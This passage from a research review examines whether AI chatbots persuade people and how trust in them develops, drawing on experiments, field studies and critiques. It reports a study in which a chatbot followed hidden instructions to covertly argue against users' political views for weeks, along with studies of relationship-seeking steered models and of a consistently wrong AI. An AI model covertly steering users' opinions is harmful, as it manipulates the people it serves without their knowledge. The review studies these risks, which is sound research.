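The theory predicted all three results, and each could have turned out differently. But the result for the one-way message also fits another explanation. Salvi's team found that people agreed more with opponents they believed to be AI, and suggested that people may find it less embarrassing to concede to a machine. Someone reading a one-way message has no opponent to concede to. Telling people that the AI can be persuaded is a more specific test of the theory, because it gives them a reason to argue without obviously making it more embarrassing to give in.

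As in Metzgar's labelled conversations in the scanner, the label may also have changed what people typed, and therefore how the AI replied. Those replies could explain part of the difference in persuasion.

Other experiments have found no such advantage. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced the beliefs of 2,190 conspiracy believers by about 20%. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a later experiment in which 955 people had similar conversations. The chatbot was equally effective whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert. People may not argue much with an expert either, which could explain why the AI label made no difference, but the experiment did not test that.

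One-way messages have given mixed results. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that an AI label did not weaken messages about policies. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, readers saw a label naming a human expert or an expert AI, or no label. Stanford (2025) reports that Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, found people more receptive to opposing messages when they believed these came from AI, because they considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. But people can be willing to hear an opposing view without adopting it, and in the medical advice experiments they rated the same words lower under an AI label. The effect of a label therefore seems to depend on the subject, on whom the AI replaces and on whether people can reply.

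### Paid volunteers and the wish to please

Most of these participants joined online panels and took surveys for pay. Random assignment ensures a fair comparison among them, but people who avoid such surveys might respond differently. Hackenburg and colleagues found a significant AI advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, including groups by age and politics, so the result is less likely to depend on who signed up. However, none of those subgroups consisted of people who would refuse to talk politics with a stranger online.

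Participants who drop out after random assignment can also bias the comparison, for example if people annoyed by a chatbot leave without giving a second rating. In the *Science* experiments, 2% to 4% dropped out, and the main results stayed the same when the researchers assumed they had all kept their original opinions.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. A placebo conversation doesn't solve this problem, because someone who has heard ten minutes of arguments for a city-centre charge can guess what the study is about, while someone who has discussed gardening probably can't.

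There are several replies to this objection:

- **The slowed AI.** People who talked to it heard a case for the same policies and had the same chance to guess the purpose, yet their opinions moved by 4.2 points less than those of people who talked to the normal AI. A general wish to please would not produce that difference.
- **The donations.** People gave up real money, although pleasing a researcher for 21 pence is still cheap.
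- **The follow-up.** In September 2026 the researchers asked people for their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to politeness. That argument supports the 1.9 points that remained more than the 11 that disappeared, which could have been real changes of mind that faded or insincere agreement. The comparison between AI and human persuaders is more reliable than either effect alone, because people in both groups heard arguments for the same policies and nobody told them whether their partner was human.

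Most of the evidence is also only what people say they think, and in the earlier work on political actions, AI's effects on attitudes did not predict its effects on behaviour. In the donation experiment, AI changed behaviour on the same day, but when people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's nor the canvassers' conversations had a detectable effect on what they gave.

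Attention is probably the biggest difference between these experiments and everyday life. Participants in the *Science* experiments could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so they continued by choice. But they had already set aside time for a study, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade people to open the chat. The effects may also be smaller for opinions people have held for years. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans talked with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It moved their preferences by only a couple of points, though that is more than campaign advertisements typically achieve.

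Two essays from late 2026 doubt that the laboratory results carry over outside the lab. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but expects real influence to be harder to achieve. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is evidence against very large effects but much weaker evidence against small ones, because a shift of one or two points among people who talked to a chatbot would be almost impossible to detect without a control group.

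### Persuasion and trust

These experiments show that AI can change opinions, but they don't show that people trust it more. In the moral advice study, a language model changed people's judgments as much as human advisers did, although people trusted it less. Trust doesn't guarantee persuasion either, since someone may trust a chatbot's recipes but ignore what it says about immigration.

People's impressions of honesty were also a poor guide to accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Participants could therefore have trusted the AI to be honest without that trust reflecting how accurate it was.

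Some evidence links trust with persuasion. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians talked to language models about subjects such as climate change. People who trusted language models more, according to a questionnaire completed before each conversation, afterwards reported that their opinions had changed more. But the study did not assign people their level of trust, and those with more trust also tended to be more agreeable and outgoing. An agreeable person may be more likely to tell researchers that a conversation was influential. The title overstates the findings, because the study relied on people's own reports of how much their opinions had changed and had no group that skipped the conversations.

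To find out whether trust causes persuasion, researchers would have to vary people's trust at random. Half the participants could first watch a chatbot answer nine of ten factual questions correctly, while the other half watched it answer only five correctly. A short questionnaire would check whether this had changed trust. Everyone would then read an identical argument from the chatbot, because in a live conversation the two groups would soon receive different replies. If opinions moved by eight points after the good record and five after the poor one, the record would have caused a three-point difference.

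That difference might still come from attention rather than trust, since people may read more carefully after watching a chatbot do well. Researchers could separate the two by giving some participants claims they can check against a source on the screen, and others claims they have to take on the chatbot's word. The chatbot's record should matter more for the claims people can't check if trust is the cause, and about equally for both kinds if attention is.

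Persuasion might also cause trust, because people may think better of a chatbot that has just changed their minds. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people strong or weak arguments and measuring their trust afterwards. Many studies ask about trust and opinions together at the end of a conversation, so they can't show which one changed the other.

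## Does the influence of AI build up or fade over weeks?

The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions minutes after a single conversation, but many people use the same chatbot every day. Its influence could grow as they get used to it and hear its arguments again, or shrink as the novelty wears off and they notice its mistakes. To find out, researchers use longitudinal designs, which measure the same people repeatedly over days, weeks or months.

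### What repeated measurement adds

Repeated measurement shows the order of events. If a woman's trust in a chatbot rises in the second week and she starts following its advice in the fourth, the new habit can't have caused the rise in trust, although a friend's recommendation may have caused both. Researchers can also see whether an effect fades, and whether people who have more conversations, say ten instead of two, change more. Like a within-person comparison in a scanner, repeated measurement also removes lasting differences between people, such as how generously they use a rating scale.

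None of this makes up for a lack of random assignment. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people for a year and find that daily users of a chatbot come to trust it more than monthly users. Daily use may have increased their trust, or people who were already warming to AI may have chosen to use it more. Assigning use at random rules out the second explanation, but it makes the study less realistic, since people paid to chat for five minutes a day may not behave like people who open the app because they want something.

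Drop-out can mislead researchers in either design. Suppose 100 people rate their trust in a chatbot from 0 to 10. Sixty of them give it 6 and forty give it 3, so the average is 4.8. Nobody's opinion changes over the next month, but 30 of the 40 doubters get bored and leave. The remaining 70 people average 5.6, so comparing the first survey with the last shows a rise in trust that never happened.

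Researchers can avoid this false rise by analysing only the people who finished, whose average trust was 5.6 at both surveys. But if the 30 left because the chatbot had disappointed them, and their trust had fallen from 3 to 1, the true average would have dropped from 4.8 to 4.2 while the average among those who finished stayed the same. In a randomised study, researchers should therefore check that each group lost similar numbers and similar kinds of people.

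### Eight weeks of covert arguments

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot that people already use starts quietly arguing with them. The researchers built a chatbot app with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks to get used to the app, 3,160 people entered the experiment, which was about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions.

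| Randomly assigned group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Hidden instructions to argue against the user's view | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against the user's view |

The hidden instructions told the chatbot to mention basic income only when a conversation already touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, and then at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. All participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, on any subject.

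After eight weeks, the covert group's views had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side compared with the other two groups (confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. Covert persuasion shifted that vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

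The "21 to 1" ratio is less precise than it sounds, because the interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. All three questions together use more of the information in people's answers and give a ratio of about ten to one. Drop-out is unlikely to explain the difference, since 81% of each group answered the final survey.

The covert effect also showed no sign of building up. In seven weekly surveys, the covert group's answers to one of the three questions never differed detectably from the other groups' answers, and the estimates didn't grow.

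### Why the open conversation had more effect

This is partly because the covert arguments seldom reached people. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had never encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's app, but 40% of the covert group still never encountered basic income during the eight weeks.

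Rarity doesn't explain the whole gap, however. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions had no effect on anyone else, the effect on the people they reached is the average effect divided by that share:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. More exposure didn't increase the effect either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would get. The third of people with the most predicted openings encountered 2.4 times as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

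The covert arguments were also much weaker. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical open one. This fits the British experiments, in which the most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims.

Timing also made the gap look larger, because people in the open conversation answered questions immediately afterwards, while people in the covert group might have seen the last argument weeks before. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, compared with 0.07 for everyone reached. This suggests the effect fades, but people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from others in many ways.

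Nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, but cancelled it after seeing how small the covert effect was. Other evidence suggests that such effects shrink over weeks or months rather than vanishing at once. In a side experiment in the same app, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had instructions to praise social media. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later 0.10 remained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

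Some of the 21 points may also be a demand effect, since people rated the open conversation as a much stronger attempt to persuade them than the control group rated its chat about autumn.

The experiment doesn't show that covert persuasion by a company would fail. It tested one issue and a restrained set of instructions. The researchers did not train the model to persuade, as a company could, or have it rely on biased sources. Participants had used the app for only a month, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. Other features probably made the covert effect larger than it would be in ordinary life, including the payments, the suggested topics and the choice of basic income, which the researchers picked because few people have firm views on it.

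Users' average trust in the app rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 in the four weeks before the experiment, when there was no comparison group. At the end, the covert group trusted the app as much as the control group did, but found it slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it (about 0.11 standard deviations for each), which a trust question alone would have missed. People who had trusted the app beforehand moved more in response to the covert arguments than those who hadn't (0.060 against 0.021), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.38).

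### A month of daily conversation

In other randomised studies, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot every day and measured loneliness, attachment and reliance instead of political opinion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

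People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Lonely people may talk for longer, so this comparison has the same weakness as a study of people who chose to use AI.

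Fang and colleagues asked about trust only at the end of their study. People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but one measurement can't show which came first. Everyone used a chatbot, so the study also can't show whether a month of use raises or lowers trust compared with no use.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions, from cold and formal to one that sought a relationship with the user. The "neural" in the title refers to the model's artificial network, and the researchers did not measure anyone's brain. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Participants answered on scales from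 0 to 100.

| Rating | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|
| How engaging the warm versions were | Fell 0.17 points per conversation |
| How engaging the cold versions were | Rose 0.19 points per conversation |
| How helpful the AI was, all versions | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by the AI, all versions | Fell 1.7 points per week |
| Sadness when conversations ended, all versions | Rose 1.9 points per week |

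The AI's influence built up on one measure and faded on others. Warm versions led cold ones on engagement by 11 points at the start and about 4 at the end, so a study of one conversation would have overestimated their appeal. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so the rise may partly reflect the end of the study.

Participants' behaviour also suggested growing attachment. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

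Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance combines acting on the AI's advice with wanting to discuss problems with it. In the first week, people assigned to emotional topics scored 7 points higher than those assigned to politics, and in the fourth week they scored 10 points higher. The main results don't include a trust scale, and people may rely on the AI in this way more because talking to it is comforting than because they believe it is right.

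Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, measured several attitudes more often but over a shorter period. Participants sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. One version used no personal information, one drew on earlier conversations and one drew on the participant's answers to a long questionnaire. With all three, participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence, how close they felt to it and their willingness to take its advice rose from day to day. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions five times.

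Drop-out can't explain the whole rise in closeness. Of the 1,107 people who began the study, 108 left, and Akbulut and colleagues analysed 992 of those who finished. Closeness ratings rose by about 0.15 points a day, or 0.6 over the study. To cancel that rise in the average, the people who left would have had to lower their ratings by about 5.5 points each, but the average rating was about 4. Drop-out could still have caused a smaller bias, because people who disliked the advice had the most reason to leave.

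### Trust after repeated mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people calibrate their trust in AI over repeated conversations by varying how often the AI was right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 in a single sitting. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, students could change their answer before seeing the correct one.

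In conversations where the AI disagreed with the student, the always-right AI persuaded the student 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The always-wrong AI's success rate fell from 56% to 35%. The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about. The always-wrong AI persuaded the student 61% of the time on that question, even after four wrong arguments in a row. Students guessing in line with their own confidence would have switched about 40% of the time.

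This learning depended on seeing the correct answers. Across all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who got this feedback followed helpful AIs 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. People without feedback followed helpful AIs 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, so accuracy did not increase the AI's influence. Most advice outside a laboratory comes without quick feedback. Someone who takes a chatbot's tax advice may not get a penalty until months later, or may never learn that the advice cost them money.

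Results from field studies may differ where users can judge the output themselves. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI over time despite recognising its imperfections. Experts may notice an error at once and learn which tasks the system handles well, so their trust can rise overall while remaining selective.

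In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Guo (2026) had participants do a building task with either a person or a human-like robot. They filled in trust questionnaires at the start, after their teammate made a mistake, and after the teammate apologized with an explanation and a promise. Participants trusted the robot less at first, but their trust in it returned to its starting level after the apology. Trust in the person fell more sharply after the mistake, as it did after false alarms in the luggage-scanner study, and didn't fully recover.

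The apology always came after the mistake, so trust may have recovered because of the apology or because the teammate went on to work normally. The questionnaire measured beliefs about the robot separately from willingness to rely on it. People came to see the robot as more benevolent, but at the end the gap between their willingness to rely on the robot and on the human widened again.

### Brain activity over four months of essay writing

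*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), an EEG study from the MIT Media Lab, is the best-known attempt to follow brain activity over repeated use of a chatbot. According to WBUR (2025), the researchers asked 54 college students in the Boston area to write essays on topics from the SAT, a US university admissions test. The students were split into three groups of 18, of which one could use ChatGPT, one could use Google and one could use neither. They stayed in the same groups for three sessions. In a fourth, people from the ChatGPT group wrote unaided and people from the unaided group used ChatGPT.

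Kosmyna and colleagues measured connectivity, the statistical links between signals at different electrodes. They reported that it was strongest in students who wrote unaided and weakest in ChatGPT users, who also remembered their essays worst and felt the least ownership of them. When the ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, they did not fully catch up. The researchers called the supposed lasting harm "cognitive debt".

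The evidence that a negative effect builds up depends heavily on the fourth session, which only 18 people completed. They were split between two directions of switching, so the groups averaged nine people. In a single comparison between two groups of nine, the difference must be about one standard deviation to be significant, compared with about 0.7 for the original groups of 18.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the design needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Their other objections concern the analysis and the fourth session:

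- **Number of tests.** The team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes and didn't explain clearly how it corrected for them. Without any correction, about 50 would be significant by chance.
- **Counting connections.** A "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer of them need not have weaker brain activity overall.
- **Familiar topics.** Students in the fourth session wrote about topics they had already met. No group kept its original tool on a familiar topic, so practice could explain some of the changes.
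- **Inconsistent reporting.** The results section and the discussion give opposite accounts of which group quoted its essays better in the fourth session.

In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna's team asks people not to say that the study shows chatbots making users "dumb" or causing "brain rot". In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, other scientists warn against reading too much into the small experiment.

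Even a larger version of the study would provide little evidence about trust, because the researchers decided who used ChatGPT and the main outcomes were connectivity, memory and the sense of authorship. The EEG comparison at best shows how engaged people were in the writing. Stanković and colleagues point out that it may not show even that, because lower connectivity can also reflect a change of strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation.

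### Combining random assignment, trust games and scans

None of these studies combines random assignment to weeks of AI use, repeated choices with money at stake, and brain scans. A study that did could randomly assign 384 people to three groups of 128. Everyone would answer difficult questions for ten minutes a day over four weeks and then see the correct answers. One group would get advice from a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, another from one that was right 60% of the time, and the third would use a search engine.

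Once a week, participants would play one trust game with the chatbot and another with a stranger, and a real recipient would get the chatbot's winnings. The researchers would withhold the results until the end, so that only the daily advice could change people's trust. If the group with the accurate chatbot raised its weekly transfer from 50 points to 65, while the search-engine group went from 50 to 55, the accurate chatbot would have added 10 points to the transfer. The game with a stranger would show whether people had simply become more generous. Another round three months later would show how much of the change had lasted.

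The researchers would scan 64 people from each chatbot group before and after the four weeks, while the participants judged advice that was sometimes wrong. This would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-standard-deviation difference between the groups in how much a brain response changed. At $1,000 an hour, two one-hour scans per person would cost about $256,000. Comparing the groups matters because people find a second scan less strange than the first.

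The games would be enough to show that trust had changed, but the scans could help explain why. People with an accurate chatbot might become more confident in it but still examine each question, or they might stop examining the questions at all. If they stop, activity should fall in the brain areas that process the question, even before the advice appears. The researchers could test this more cheaply with reading times and eye movements, so they should record those too and report what the scans add.

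The first scan might also predict whose trust would rise, but to be useful it would have to predict this better than a questionnaire and people's earlier choices do. Low test-retest reliability would make that difficult, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.25 for a study of 128 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Two scans can't show whether the brain response changed before or after trust did. A third scan after the first week would help, but it would cost another $128,000. Researchers should also invite everyone back for the final scan and games, including people who had stopped using the chatbot. If only satisfied users returned, the study could find a rise in trust and a matching change in the brain that were entirely due to the missing users.
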